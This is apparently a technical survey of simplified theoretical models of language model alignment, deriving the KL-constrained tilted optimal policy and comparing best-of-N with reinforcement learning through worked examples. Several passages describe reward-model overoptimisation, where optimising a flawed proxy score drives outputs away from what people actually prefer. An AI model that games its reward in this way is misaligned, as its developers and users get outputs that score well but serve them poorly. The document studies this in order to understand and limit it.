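# Reward, sample budget and divergence in simplified models of language model alignment

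## Alignment as a trade of reward against divergence

In language model development, alignment is a stage after initial training in which developers change a model's outputs to ones people prefer, such as more helpful or less harmful answers. One strand of machine-learning theory treats the model before alignment as a known probability distribution over texts. The task is to find another distribution that stays close to it but whose texts earn a higher average score. Two numbers then describe the result of any alignment method: how much the average score rose and how far the distribution moved. In simple enough cases, one can work out on paper how the rise in score depends on the distance moved.

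### Responses, rewards and nats

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a fixed prompt, a language model is therefore a probability distribution over responses. The theory depends only on this distribution, not on the neural network that computes it.

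The reference model, p in the formulas below, is the model before alignment, and π is the aligned model. Developers have usually already pretrained the reference model on text and fine-tuned it to follow instructions, as *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) describes.

The reward r(y) is a number that scores a response y to the prompt. A second neural network, the reward model, usually computes it. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed people pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post and trained a reward model to predict which one they would prefer. On their scale, the difference between two summaries' rewards is the log odds that people prefer the first to the second, so a summary that scores one unit higher should be preferred about 73% of the time. Because such a model only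 approximates human judgement, researchers distinguish the true reward, which measures what people want, from the proxy reward, which is the score that developers optimise.

The distance between the two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖p) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / p(y) )

The divergence is the log ratio of the aligned model's probability to the reference model's, averaged over the aligned model's outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

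A toy example from Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, is small enough to do by hand. The model has no prompt and only two possible responses, each with probability 1/2. The bad response earns reward 0 and the good one earns 1. Suppose that alignment raises the probability of the good response to 3/4. The expected reward goes from 0.5 to 0.75, and the divergence is

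0.75 log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 log(0.25/0.5) = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats.

The same sum for other probabilities gives the following.

| Probability of the good response (= expected reward) | KL from the reference, in nats | Nats per unit of reward gained since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | – |
| 0.75 | 0.131 | 0.52 |
| 0.90 | 0.368 | 1.58 |
| 1.00 | 0.693 | 3.25 |

As the model moves away from the reference, each further gain in reward requires a larger increase in divergence. In the last row, the aligned model never gives the bad response, which made up half of the reference model's output, yet its divergence from the reference is only log 2. The divergence in the opposite direction, KL(p‖π), would be infinite. The commonly used direction, KL(π‖p), therefore penalizes a model lightly for no longer producing some responses and heavily for producing responses the reference model almost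 never gave.

*Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 OpenAI post by Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao, gives a way to interpret larger divergences. If one samples from the reference model until a response falls in a chosen set, the resulting distribution's divergence from the reference model is minus the natural log of the set's probability under that model. One nat corresponds to accepting only responses from a set that makes up 37% of the reference model's output, and ten nats to a set that makes up about one response in 22,000.

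### Reinforcement learning and best-of-N

Theoretical work on this trade mostly compares two methods. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself: the model samples responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. To keep the model near its starting point, developers put the divergence into the objective. They can do so as a penalty,

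maximise E[r(y)] − λ KL(π‖p),

or as a constraint,

maximise E[r(y)] subject to KL(π‖p) ≤ Δ,

where the expectation runs over responses from π. The penalty λ is a price, the amount of reward that one nat must bring in to be worth spending. The KL budget Δ is a cap. In the two-response example, moving from 0.75 to 0.90 gains 0.15 of reward and costs 0.237 nats, so the move pays at λ = 0.5 and does not pay at λ = 1. A higher price leaves the best model closer to the reference, in the same way as a smaller budget, and both problems have solutions of one form, the tilted policy, which multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/λ) and renormalises.

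Beirami and colleagues formulate the problem with a penalty on divergence, as do Monteiro Paes and colleagues, while Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) use a constraint in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*. The penalty is easier to implement. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the log ratio log(π(y)/p(y)) from the score of each sampled summary, which on average subtracts that multiple of the KL divergence. They then used PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) to optimise the resulting score.

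Best-of-N draws N independent responses from the reference model, scores them and returns the one with the highest reward, without changing the model's weights. It needs no access to the model's probabilities. It depends only on how the reward ranks responses, so any rescaling that preserves the order gives the same output. Each answer takes more computation at the time of use because the model must generate N responses.

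Best-of-N involves no training, but the responses it returns follow a new distribution, which has its own expected reward and KL divergence. In the two-response example, best-of-2 returns the bad response only when both draws are bad, which happens a quarter of the time, so it corresponds to the 0.75 row of the table. The number of samples N therefore controls the trade between reward and divergence, as λ or Δ does in reinforcement learning, and one can plot both methods on the same axes.

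### Why limit the divergence at all

If reward were the only concern, the best model would always return the highest-scoring response to each prompt. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and Perez (2022) call this distribution collapse, in which maximising reward without a KL term turns the language model into a degenerate distribution. Researchers give two main reasons for stopping well short of this.

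One is that the reference model can do many things the reward does not measure. Monteiro Paes and colleagues treat the divergence as a proxy for how much of that general ability survives alignment, and Beirami and colleagues take a small divergence to mean that the reference model's capabilities are largely intact. The proxy is rather loose. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that a very small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence, and that other changes add divergence without affecting the reward at all. For example, if a harmful response that the reference model gives once in a thousand times becomes ten times as likely, and all other responses are scaled down in proportion, the divergence is 0.014 nats. That is about a tenth of the divergence from the modest shift from 0.5 to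 0.75 above.

The other reason is that the reward is flawed. A reward model is trained on a limited set of comparisons and is most reliable on text that resembles them. Stiennon and colleagues justified their penalty partly because it keeps the summaries from drifting too far from those in the reward model's training data. They also wanted it to keep the policy exploring and to deter it from collapsing to a single mode. To test the danger of drift, they trained policies with progressively weaker penalties against an early version of their reward model. People liked the summaries more after light optimisation. With heavier optimisation, people's ratings fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the predictions became negatively correlated with human preference. Gao and colleagues call this effect overoptimisation.

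A penalty is not necessarily the right way to limit the model's divergence. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the true reward. Its effect was much like that of stopping training earlier, though they warn that the finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

### From summaries and web search to theory

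Best-of-N entered this literature when Stiennon and colleagues used it to test how well automatic measures of summary quality hold up under optimisation. They drew up to 2,048 summaries per post, kept the one that a given measure ranked highest, and asked people to judge the winners. Human approval peaked sooner and at a lower level when they optimised ROUGE, an older measure based on word overlap with a human-written summary, than when they optimised their reward models. They also noticed that best-of-N and PPO gave summaries of similar quality at equal average reward, but the PPO policy had a larger KL divergence from the reference model. In a footnote, they give the divergence of best-of-N as log N − (N−1)/N.

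A year later, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used the method in *WebGPT*. They trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions with the help of a text-based web browser, and sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers at a time. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same starting model 68% of the time. When the starting model was instead trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model, the figure was 58%, although best-of-64 required no further training of the starting model. The comparison is uneven, because best-of-64 used far more computation per answer and could visit many more websites before the reward model chose among the results. Nakano and colleagues offer both differences as possible explanations.

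The formula from the footnote reached a wider audience through *Measuring Goodhart's law*. Hilton and Gao used it to compare how far the two methods diverge from the original model. In settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached a divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and best-of-N would need N of around 60,000 to reach the same divergence. They warned that "not all nats are equal", since at small divergences best-of-N achieves more per nat than reinforcement learning.

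Analytical papers followed from 2024. In a paper first posted that January, Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula commonly quoted as an equality is an upper bound. Yang and colleagues then showed that best-of-N approaches the optimum of the constrained problem for a very simple kind of language model and long outputs. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived the largest attainable reward gain without restricting the form of the model or the reward. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026), the most recent paper in this line, extends Yang and colleagues' comparison to tokens that depend on preceding tokens.

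### What the simplified models leave out

In a real training run, it is hard to tell why a method fell short. The optimiser may have stalled, the reward may have been wrong, or there may have been no more reward to gain at that divergence. A simplified model that can be solved exactly gives the maximum reward at a given divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue that without this maximum, nobody can tell whether current techniques are close to the best possible. However, such models are less realistic. Yang and colleagues concede that their assumptions may not reflect complex real-world scenarios, and Balasundaram and Rameshwar call the same setting a toy. These papers rely mainly on seven simplifications.

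- The optimum is reached exactly. The theory describes the best distribution for a given budget, whereas a training algorithm only searches for it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured the gap on a safety task and a summarisation task: best-of-N came close to the theoretical limit, while PPO and the related algorithm GRPO stayed well below it.
- Tokens are independent. A memoryless model draws every token from the same distribution whatever came before, so it cannot even learn that a full stop seldom follows "the".
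- Reward is additive. The score of a response is the sum of scores for single tokens or adjacent pairs. This suits a penalty on repeated words. It does not suit a mathematical proof, where one wrong line spoils the rest.
- Outputs are long. The comparison of best-of-N with the optimum holds in the limit of many tokens, with N growing exponentially in the length. At 0.11 nats per token, a value Yang and colleagues use in an example, ten tokens call for about 3 samples and a hundred tokens for about 60,000.
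- No two responses tie in reward, and none is likely to be drawn twice. This is plausible for a long essay and false for a question with a one-word answer. The two-response example breaks it completely, since any three draws must contain a repeat.
- Reward tails are light, meaning that extremely high scores are extremely rare under the reference model, as they would be with a bell curve. The condition matters most for the errors in a proxy. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a paper on KL penalties and flawed rewards, shows that when those errors have heavy tails, some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy reward and are no more useful than the base model.
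- The proxy equals the true reward, so that every gain in the score is a gain in what people want.

The papers do not all rely on the same assumptions. Yang and colleagues assume independent tokens, additive reward and long outputs. Beirami and colleagues allow any dependence between tokens, and assume there are no ties mainly to simplify the formula for the best-of-N distribution. Monteiro Paes and colleagues make none of these assumptions, but their ceiling is still that of a policy that solves the penalised problem exactly.

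## The optimal policy for a fixed KL budget

For any language model p and reward r, the policy with the highest expected reward within a KL budget is the tilted policy, proportional to p(y) exp(r(y)/λ). If one response scores one unit higher than another, tilting multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by exp(1/λ), whatever their original probabilities.

### Deriving the tilted policy

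Fix a prompt and suppose that the number of possible responses is finite, as it is for texts up to a given length. The method of Lagrange multipliers replaces the constraint KL(π‖p) ≤ Δ with a charge of λ for every nat above the budget:

L(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − λ [ Σ π(y) log( π(y)/p(y) ) − Δ ]

For a fixed λ, this is the penalised objective plus the constant λΔ, so the same derivation solves both problems. In their appendix, Yang and colleagues gather all the terms that contain π into a single KL divergence, much as one completes the square in a quadratic, instead of differentiating with respect to every π(y), as is standard. They minimise the negative of the reward, so the steps below reverse their signs to maximise the reward.

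First, take −λ outside the sum:

L(π) = −λ Σ π(y) [ log( π(y)/p(y) ) − r(y)/λ ] + λΔ

Since r/λ is the log of exp(r/λ), it can move inside the other logarithm:

L(π) = −λ Σ π(y) log( π(y) / ( p(y) exp(r(y)/λ) ) ) + λΔ

The sum now looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominators p(y) exp(r(y)/λ) do not add up to one. Let Z be their total, the normalising constant, and let τ be the tilted policy:

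Z = Σ p(y) exp(r(y)/λ),  τ(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

Each denominator equals Z τ(y), and therefore

L(π) = −λ KL(π‖τ) + λ log Z + λΔ.

Only the first term depends on π, and it reaches its maximum of zero only when π = τ. The tilted policy is therefore the unique maximiser.

This settles the penalised problem. For the constrained one, choose λ so that the tilted policy uses up the budget exactly, KL(τ‖p) = Δ. Then for any policy π within the budget,

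E_π[r] ≤ L(π) ≤ L(τ) = E_τ[r].

The first inequality holds because π does not exceed the budget, so the penalty in L is zero or negative. The second is the result just derived, and it is strict unless π = τ. Therefore τ has strictly higher reward than every other policy within the budget.

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues proved the penalised version in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022), two years before Yang and colleagues, who acknowledge it. They remark that Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 paper on fine-tuning from human preferences mentions the optimal policy without a derivation or reference.

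In the same year, Korbak and Perez read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/λ) is the evidence, and the tilted policy is the posterior. If the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, then at λ = 1 the tilted policy is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive.

The derivation treats a response as a single object, so it holds however the tokens within the response depend on one another. Balasundaram and Rameshwar obtain the same formula from the same Lagrangian for tokens with memory. The solution to the penalised problem also has the same form when there are several prompts. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the argument that the overall objective is an average of separate objectives, one per prompt, so the best policy is the tilted one for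 each prompt.

With several prompts, though, a penalty and a budget are not quite interchangeable. A single λ produces a larger KL divergence on prompts where the reward varies widely across responses, and none where every response scores the same. Yang and colleagues impose the budget Δ on each prompt separately, which generally requires a different λ for each.

### From price to budget and back

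For a single prompt, λ and Δ determine each other, and the link between them is the log of the normalising constant. It is easier to work with the tilt strength α = 1/λ, which is zero for the reference model and grows as the penalty weakens. Write

log Z(α) = log Σ p(y) exp(α r(y)).

Its derivative with respect to α is Σ r(y) p(y) exp(α r(y)) / Z(α), which is the average reward under the tilted policy:

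E_τ[r] = d log Z / dα

The divergence follows from the formula for τ. Since log( τ(y)/p(y) ) = α r(y) − log Z(α), averaging over τ gives

KL(τ‖p) = α E_τ[r] − log Z(α).

One function of one variable therefore determines both the reward gain and the KL divergence at each point on the best attainable trade-off. It depends only on the reference model and the reward, so developers can estimate it before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues do this by drawing responses from the reference model, scoring them, and averaging exp(r/λ) and r exp(r/λ) over the sample. They also write the reward gain as λ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the optimal policy and the reference model.

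Differentiating again shows why each budget has exactly one price. The second derivative of log Z is the variance of the reward under the tilted policy, so

d E_τ[r] / dα = Var_τ(r),  d KL(τ‖p) / dα = α Var_τ(r).

If the responses do not all have the same reward, the variance is positive, so expected reward and divergence both increase with α. Each divergence therefore corresponds to only one α, which bisection can find for a given budget. Dividing the rate of increase in expected reward by that in divergence gives 1/α = λ, so λ is also the extra reward per unit of divergence from a small increase in the budget. At small α, the gain in reward is roughly proportional to α and the divergence to α², which gives the square-root law relating the two.

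### Three outcomes and 0.11 nats

Yang and colleagues illustrate their results with a model that has three possible outputs. The reference probabilities are 1/5, 3/10 and 1/2, and the rewards are log 6, 0 and log 2, or about 1.792, 0 and 0.693, so the output with the highest reward is also the least likely. The reference model's average reward is 0.2 × 1.792 + 0.5 × 0.693 = 0.705.

With these rewards the exponentials become powers, and the normalising constant is

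Z(α) = 0.2 × 6^α + 0.3 + 0.5 × 2^α.

Suppose the budget is 0.11 nats. A tilt strength of 0.5 spends 0.053 nats and a strength of 1 spends 0.221, so the answer lies between them. Narrowing the interval gives α ≈ 0.709, or λ ≈ 1.41. The three terms of Z are then 0.712, 0.300 and 0.817, with a total of 1.830, and dividing by the total gives the policy (0.389, 0.164, 0.447). Its expected reward is 1.007, a gain of 0.302. The divergence can be checked directly from the definition:

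0.389 log(0.389/0.2) + 0.164 log(0.164/0.3) + 0.447 log(0.447/0.5) = 0.259 − 0.099 − 0.050 = 0.110 nats.

The route through log Z agrees: 0.709 × 1.007 − 0.604 = 0.110. Other tilt strengths give the following.

| α | λ | Probabilities of the three outputs | log Z | Expected reward | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.200, 0.300, 0.500 | 0 | 0.705 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.327, 0.200, 0.472 | 0.403 | 0.914 | 0.053 |
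| 0.709 | 1.41 | 0.389, 0.164, 0.447 | 0.604 | 1.007 | 0.110 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.480, 0.120, 0.400 | 0.916 | 1.137 | 0.221 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.758, 0.032, 0.211 | 2.251 | 1.504 | 0.756 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.969, 0.001, 0.030 | 5.589 | 1.757 | 1.438 |
| no limit | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | no limit | 1.792 | 1.609 |

The third output loses probability from the start because its reward of 0.693 is just below the starting average of 0.705. Under a tilt, an output gains probability only while its reward exceeds the current average.

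Yang and colleagues also draw the example as a triangle in which each point is a distribution over the three outputs. The policies within the budget fill a rounded region around the reference model, and policies with equal expected reward lie on a straight line. The optimal policy is the last point of the region that this line touches as it moves towards higher reward. As the budget grows, the optimal policy traces a curve from the reference model towards the corner that represents the best output.

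Yang and colleagues describe the reward as the "negative log likelihood" of a second distribution q, but their formula sets q equal to exp(r), so r = log q, the log likelihood. The rest of their algebra follows the formula. In the example, q is (2/3, 1/9, 2/9). Its logs are the rewards above minus log 9, and subtracting the same constant from every reward leaves the tilted policy unchanged because the constant cancels in Z. If the reward were the negative log likelihood, the second output would have the highest reward and the policy would tilt toward outputs with low q.

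### Where extra budget stops helping

As α grows without limit, all the probability moves to the first output. The divergence approaches log(1/0.2) = log 5, about 1.609 nats, and the reward approaches its maximum of log 6. A budget of 2 nats would leave 0.39 nats unused, since the reward can't increase any further. Yang and colleagues define α as the value at which the divergence equals Δ, but no finite α satisfies this for budgets of log 5 or more.

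In general, the KL ceiling is minus the log of the reference probability of the best response. It matters mostly for short answers. If the best response is 200 tokens long and its tokens have an average log probability of −1 under the reference model, the ceiling is 200 nats, far above the roughly ten nats at which reinforcement learning typically begins to harm performance on the true objective.

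Several responses may tie for the highest reward, as happens when a checker marks each answer simply right or wrong. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out this case. Without a penalty, a policy that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that varies its correct answers, and nothing in the objective separates them. With a penalty that shrinks towards zero, the tilted policy approaches the reference model conditioned on being correct, which keeps the relative probabilities of all the correct answers. Among policies that are always correct, this one has the smallest divergence from the reference model. The reason is that, for any policy π that gives only correct answers,

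KL(π‖p) = KL(π‖p conditioned on correctness) − log(probability that p is correct),

and the first term on the right is zero only for the conditioned model.

That limit describes the exact optimum, and a training run that can reach only imperfect policies may end up elsewhere. Dymetman gives an example with five answers. Three are correct, with reference probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two are wrong, with probability 0.25 each. One policy keeps the correct answers in their original proportions but errs 7% of the time. Another errs only 2% of the time but gives the same correct answer 88% of the time. The second policy earns 0.05 more reward but diverges from the reference by 1.22 nats, compared with 0.44 for the first, so it has the higher penalised objective whenever λ is below about 0.05/0.78 = 0.064. Dymetman argues that weak penalties therefore push real models towards a handful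 of correct answers, even though the exact optimum would preserve their variety.

### Comparing methods by reward alone

Suppose that some other method also stays within the budget and earns almost as much as the optimal policy. In principle it might do so with a quite different mix of responses. Yang and colleagues rule this out in their Lemma 2. Let τ be the tilted policy with KL(τ‖p) = Δ, and let ψ be any policy with KL(ψ‖p) ≤ Δ whose expected reward is within ε of the optimum. Then

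KL(ψ‖τ) ≤ αε.

The proof takes a few lines. Because log τ(y) = log p(y) + α r(y) − log Z, every policy ψ satisfies

KL(ψ‖τ) = KL(ψ‖p) − α E_ψ[r] + log Z.

Put τ itself in place of ψ, and the left side is zero:

0 = Δ − α E_τ[r] + log Z.

Subtract the second equation from the first:

KL(ψ‖τ) = [ KL(ψ‖p) − Δ ] + α ( E_τ[r] − E_ψ[r] ).

The bracket is at most zero because ψ stays within the budget, and the last term is at most αε. The factor α converts units of reward into nats.

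In the three-outcome example, the policy ψ = (0.40, 0.20, 0.40) has a divergence of 0.107 nats from the reference model, within the budget of 0.11, and an expected reward of 0.994, 0.013 short of the optimum. By the lemma, ψ is within 0.709 × 0.013 ≈ 0.0095 nats of the optimal policy. Its actual divergence from the optimal policy is 0.0064 nats, which is lower than the bound because ψ does not use the full budget.

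With the lemma, two methods can be compared without comparing their probabilities for every possible response. It is enough to check that each method respects the budget and that its average reward is close to the best possible. Two methods that pass both checks are close to the optimal policy and therefore to each other. By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence between two distributions is αε, the probabilities they assign to any event differ by at most √(αε/2), which is about 0.07 for ε = 0.013 in the example. Yang and colleagues use the lemma to compare best-of-N with the optimal policy. The divergence of best-of-N is already known to be at most log N, so after setting the budget to log N they need only show that the two expected rewards agree.

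For the penalised problem the relation is exact. By the last line of the Lagrangian derivation, the penalised objective of a policy π is λ KL(π‖τ) below the maximum. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) call this shortfall regret and use it to measure the harm from training against a flawed judge. In the example, the shortfall for ψ is 1.41 × 0.0064 = 0.009.

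The bound weakens as the budget approaches its ceiling, because α grows without limit. With a reward gap of 0.01, the divergence is guaranteed to be below 0.007 nats at α = 0.709, but only below 0.04 at α = 4. Above the ceiling there is no finite α, so the lemma does not apply. Policies with equal reward can then behave differently if several responses tie for best. For example, one policy might repeat a single correct answer while another spreads its answers over all the correct ones, and both can fit the budget and achieve the maximum reward.

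## How much reward each unit of divergence buys

In the three-outcome example, the first 0.11 nats of divergence raised the expected reward by 0.302. Going from 0.756 to 1.438 nats, a step about six times as long, raised it by only 0.253. How fast the returns diminish depends only on how the reward is distributed across the reference model's responses. The normalising constant Z(α) is the average of exp(αr) over those responses, so two reference models with the same distribution of rewards have the same reward–KL frontier, the curve that gives the highest expected reward at each divergence. One can therefore derive a frontier from a chosen distribution of rewards without describing any text.

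The algebra is simpler if the reward is measured from its average under the reference model, μ. Let

K(α) = log E_p[ exp(α(r − μ)) ] = log Z(α) − αμ,

which statisticians call the cumulant generating function. The earlier formulas for expected reward and divergence become

gain = K′(α),  KL = α K′(α) − K(α).

Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, derived the same pair of formulas to find how wrong a simulation's result could be if the true input distribution lies within a given KL divergence of the assumed one. The simulation's result, such as a customer's waiting time in a queue, takes the place of reward in the alignment problem.

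### Gaussian, exponential and bounded rewards

If the reference model's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then K(α) = σ²α²/2. The gain is σ²α and the divergence is σ²α²/2, and eliminating α leaves

gain = σ √(2 KL).

When reward follows a bell curve, tilting shifts the curve to the right without changing its width. At every budget, the divergence in nats is exactly half the square of the reward gain in standard deviations. A gain of one standard deviation requires half a nat, two require 2 nats, and four require 8.

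Now suppose that high scores are less rare. Under an exponential distribution with mean 1, the probability of a score above x is exp(−x), and K(α) = −log(1 − α) − α for α below 1. The gain g is α/(1 − α), so that 1 − α = 1/(1 + g), and the divergence is

KL = g − log(1 + g).

For large gains the logarithm matters little, so reward grows almost in proportion to divergence. A cruder policy, which samples from the reference model until a response scores above x, shows why. Its divergence is minus the log of the acceptance probability, which is x nats, and the average accepted score is x + 1, a gain of x. Each further nat therefore adds one unit of reward, however high the threshold already is. The tilted policy needs log(1 + g) fewer nats than this filter to reach the same gain g. With a Gaussian reward, by contrast, each further unit of reward requires more divergence than the one before.

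With the exponential reward, the penalised problem has a best policy only if the penalty λ is greater than 1. An extra nat of divergence always adds more than one unit of reward, so when λ is 1 or less, more divergence always increases the reward net of the penalty. The tilted policy does not exist for α of 1 or more, because the average of exp(αr) is infinite.

A bounded reward behaves in the opposite way. Suppose the reward in the two-response example from the beginning is rescaled so that the score is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The gain cannot exceed 1, and the optimal policy reaches 1 at a divergence of log 2, or 0.693 nats. The table gives the largest gain at each budget for all three rewards, each of which has a standard deviation of 1.

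| KL budget in nats | Gaussian | Exponential | +1 or −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.141 | 0.148 | 0.141 |
| 0.1 | 0.447 | 0.516 | 0.440 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.358 | 0.904 |
| 1 | 1.414 | 2.146 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.828 | 5.937 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.472 | 12.61 | 1 |

At a hundredth of a nat the three frontiers almost coincide. At 10 nats the largest gain is more than twelve times the smallest.

### The square-root law at small budgets

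The agreement in the top row is general. Suppose that the reward is not constant and that the average of exp(αr), its moment generating function, is finite for all α in some interval around zero. Then K has a power series,

K(α) = Var·α²/2 + κ₃·α³/6 + …,

where Var is the variance of the reward under the reference model and κ₃ is the average of (r − μ)³, which is positive when the longer tail is on the high side. Substituting the series into the two formulas gives

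gain = Var·α + κ₃·α²/2 + …,  KL = Var·α²/2 + κ₃·α³/3 + ….

Keeping the leading terms, α ≈ √(2 KL/Var), and so

gain ≈ √(2 · Var · KL).

Lam also derives the next term, κ₃/(3 Var) × KL. For the exponential reward, with Var = 1 and κ₃ = 2, the two terms together give 0.514 at a budget of 0.1 nats, against a true value of 0.516. In the three-outcome example, the variance is 0.385 and κ₃ is 0.152. At 0.11 nats, the square-root term alone gives 0.291 and adding the next term gives 0.306, against a true value of 0.302.

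The more skewed the reward, the smaller the budget must be for the square-root law to hold. The correction stays below a tenth of the leading term while KL is less than about 0.18 divided by the square of the skewness, κ₃/Var^1.5. For the exponential reward, whose skewness is 2, that limit is 0.045 nats. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the reference model answers correctly 1% of the time, the skewness is almost 10 and the limit falls to 0.002 nats. The law is therefore of little use for such a reward at any budget developers would choose. A policy that always answers correctly has a divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats, and gains 0.99, whereas the law predicts 0.30.

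The law also has a version for policies that tilt towards the wrong score. Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026), in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, consider tilting by a score h and measuring the gain in another quantity V. At a small budget,

gain in V ≈ √(2 KL) · Cov(V, h)/√Var(h),

which is the correlation between V and h times the gain from tilting by V itself. A score that correlates at 0.5 with V therefore buys half as much of it per budget. Jin and colleagues train models on problems with automatically checked answers, and they add to the training signal a term that favours less likely responses. For right-or-wrong rewards, a slight addition of this kind leaves the leading gain in single-answer accuracy unchanged. It can raise the expected number of different correct answers found in several attempts, if the part of the term unrelated to correctness favours rare correct answers.

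Square-root growth appeared in training before these derivations reached the alignment literature. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that reward rose roughly linearly with √KL, and they explained this with a similar expansion. The lines for models of different sizes looked roughly parallel. The researchers suggested that, if the lines are parallel, one could predict a large model's eventual reward from its initial score and a training run on a small model. For optimal policies, parallel lines would mean that rewards vary about equally under small and large models.

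Reward can rise in a straight line with the square root of divergence even when training is not optimal. When a policy moves smoothly away from the reference model in almost any direction, its reward at first changes in proportion to the step and its divergence in proportion to the step squared. A poor direction therefore also gives a straight line, but with a lower slope.

### A ceiling for sub-Gaussian rewards

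Bai and colleagues also made what they called a bolder guess, that the line might be an upper bound on the reward at each divergence. The exponential reward shows that this cannot hold in general. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, supplied a condition under which a square-root bound does hold, and a later version by Mroueh and Nitsure keeps the result. The condition is that the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference model, which means that for some σ² and every real α,

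K(α) ≤ σ²α²/2.

A Gaussian reward satisfies this with equality, so the condition says that extreme scores are no more common than under some bell curve. Every policy π with finite divergence then obeys

E_π[r] − E_p[r] ≤ σ √(2 KL(π‖p)).

The proof starts from the identity behind Yang and colleagues' lemma, KL(π‖τ) = KL(π‖p) − α E_π[r] + log Z(α). The left side is never negative. Rearranging, and measuring reward from its average μ, gives

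α (E_π[r] − μ) ≤ KL(π‖p) + K(α),

which is one half of a result known as the Donsker–Varadhan formula. Replace K(α) by its bound and divide by α:

E_π[r] − μ ≤ KL(π‖p)/α + σ²α/2.

This holds for every positive α, so we can choose the α that minimizes the right side. That value is α = √(2 KL)/σ, where the two terms are equal and add up to σ√(2 KL).

Because π can be any policy, the ceiling applies to best-of-N as well as to reinforcement learning, and Mroueh points out that no algorithm can exceed it. The paper also quotes a textbook lemma that gives the converse: if the square-root ceiling holds for every policy, then K(α) ≤ σ²α²/2 for every positive α. So if the reward's upper tail is too heavy, then for any such ceiling, some policy exceeds it at some divergence budget.

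The σ² in the bound must be at least as large as the variance, and for skewed rewards it can be much larger. If σ² were smaller than the variance, the ceiling would lie below the small-budget law. In the problem that the model solves 1% of the time, the variance is 0.0099, but the smallest σ² that satisfies the definition is 0.107. With that σ², the ceiling at 4.50 nats is 0.98, exactly the gain of the best policy, which answers correctly 99% of the time. At smaller budgets, the ceiling lies above the frontier.

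Any reward confined to an interval of width w is sub-Gaussian with σ = w/2. Mroueh considers boundedness unrealistic because reward models usually end in a linear layer, which doesn't limit the score. If response length is capped, there are finitely many responses and the scores are therefore bounded, but the resulting bound may be too loose to be useful. If scores usually vary by 1 unit and the extremes are 20 units apart, the interval argument gives σ = 10 and a ceiling ten times as high as the square-root law gives with σ = 1.

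For somewhat heavier tails the paper uses a sub-gamma condition, K(α) ≤ σ²α²/(2(1 − cα)) for α between 0 and 1/c. The same argument then gives

gain ≤ σ √(2 KL) + c KL.

The exponential reward satisfies this with σ = c = 1. At 10 nats the bound is 14.5, and the actual best gain is 12.6. Mroueh suggests that one way to raise the bound is to find a reference model whose rewards have such tails. But this advice depends on the scale of the reward. If r is exponential, then √r ranks every response in the same order and is sub-Gaussian. Best-of-N would return the same responses under either score, even though the gain in r grows almost linearly with divergence and the gain in √r grows at most as the square root of divergence. A faster-growing frontier means better responses only if the units of reward are meaningful, as when a difference in reward is the log odds of a human preference.

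The bound limits how far a score's average can fall as well as how far it can rise, and it applies to any sub-Gaussian score, including scores that nobody optimises. It can therefore quantify the idea that a small divergence preserves the reference model's abilities. If some measure of ability has σ = 1 across the reference model's responses to a prompt, a divergence of 0.02 nats can lower its average by at most 0.2. At 10 nats the limit is about 4.5, which is too loose to offer much protection.

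If the reward is also sub-Gaussian under the aligned model, with its own constant σ_π, the theorem also holds with the two models exchanged. The gain is therefore also at most σ_π √(2 KL(p‖π)), which uses the divergence in the opposite direction. Suppose that rewards are Gaussian, with standard deviation 1 before alignment and 0.5 afterwards, and that the average has risen by 1. If alignment changes only how often each score occurs, the original bound is 1.28 and the exchanged one is 1.18. Both exceed the actual gain of 1 because some of the divergence comes from narrowing the distribution rather than raising the average.

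### Two exact identities

For the optimal policy, the two directions of the divergence together determine the gain exactly. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove this by solving the formula for the tilted policy for the reward:

r(y) = λ log( τ(y)/p(y) ) + λ log Z.

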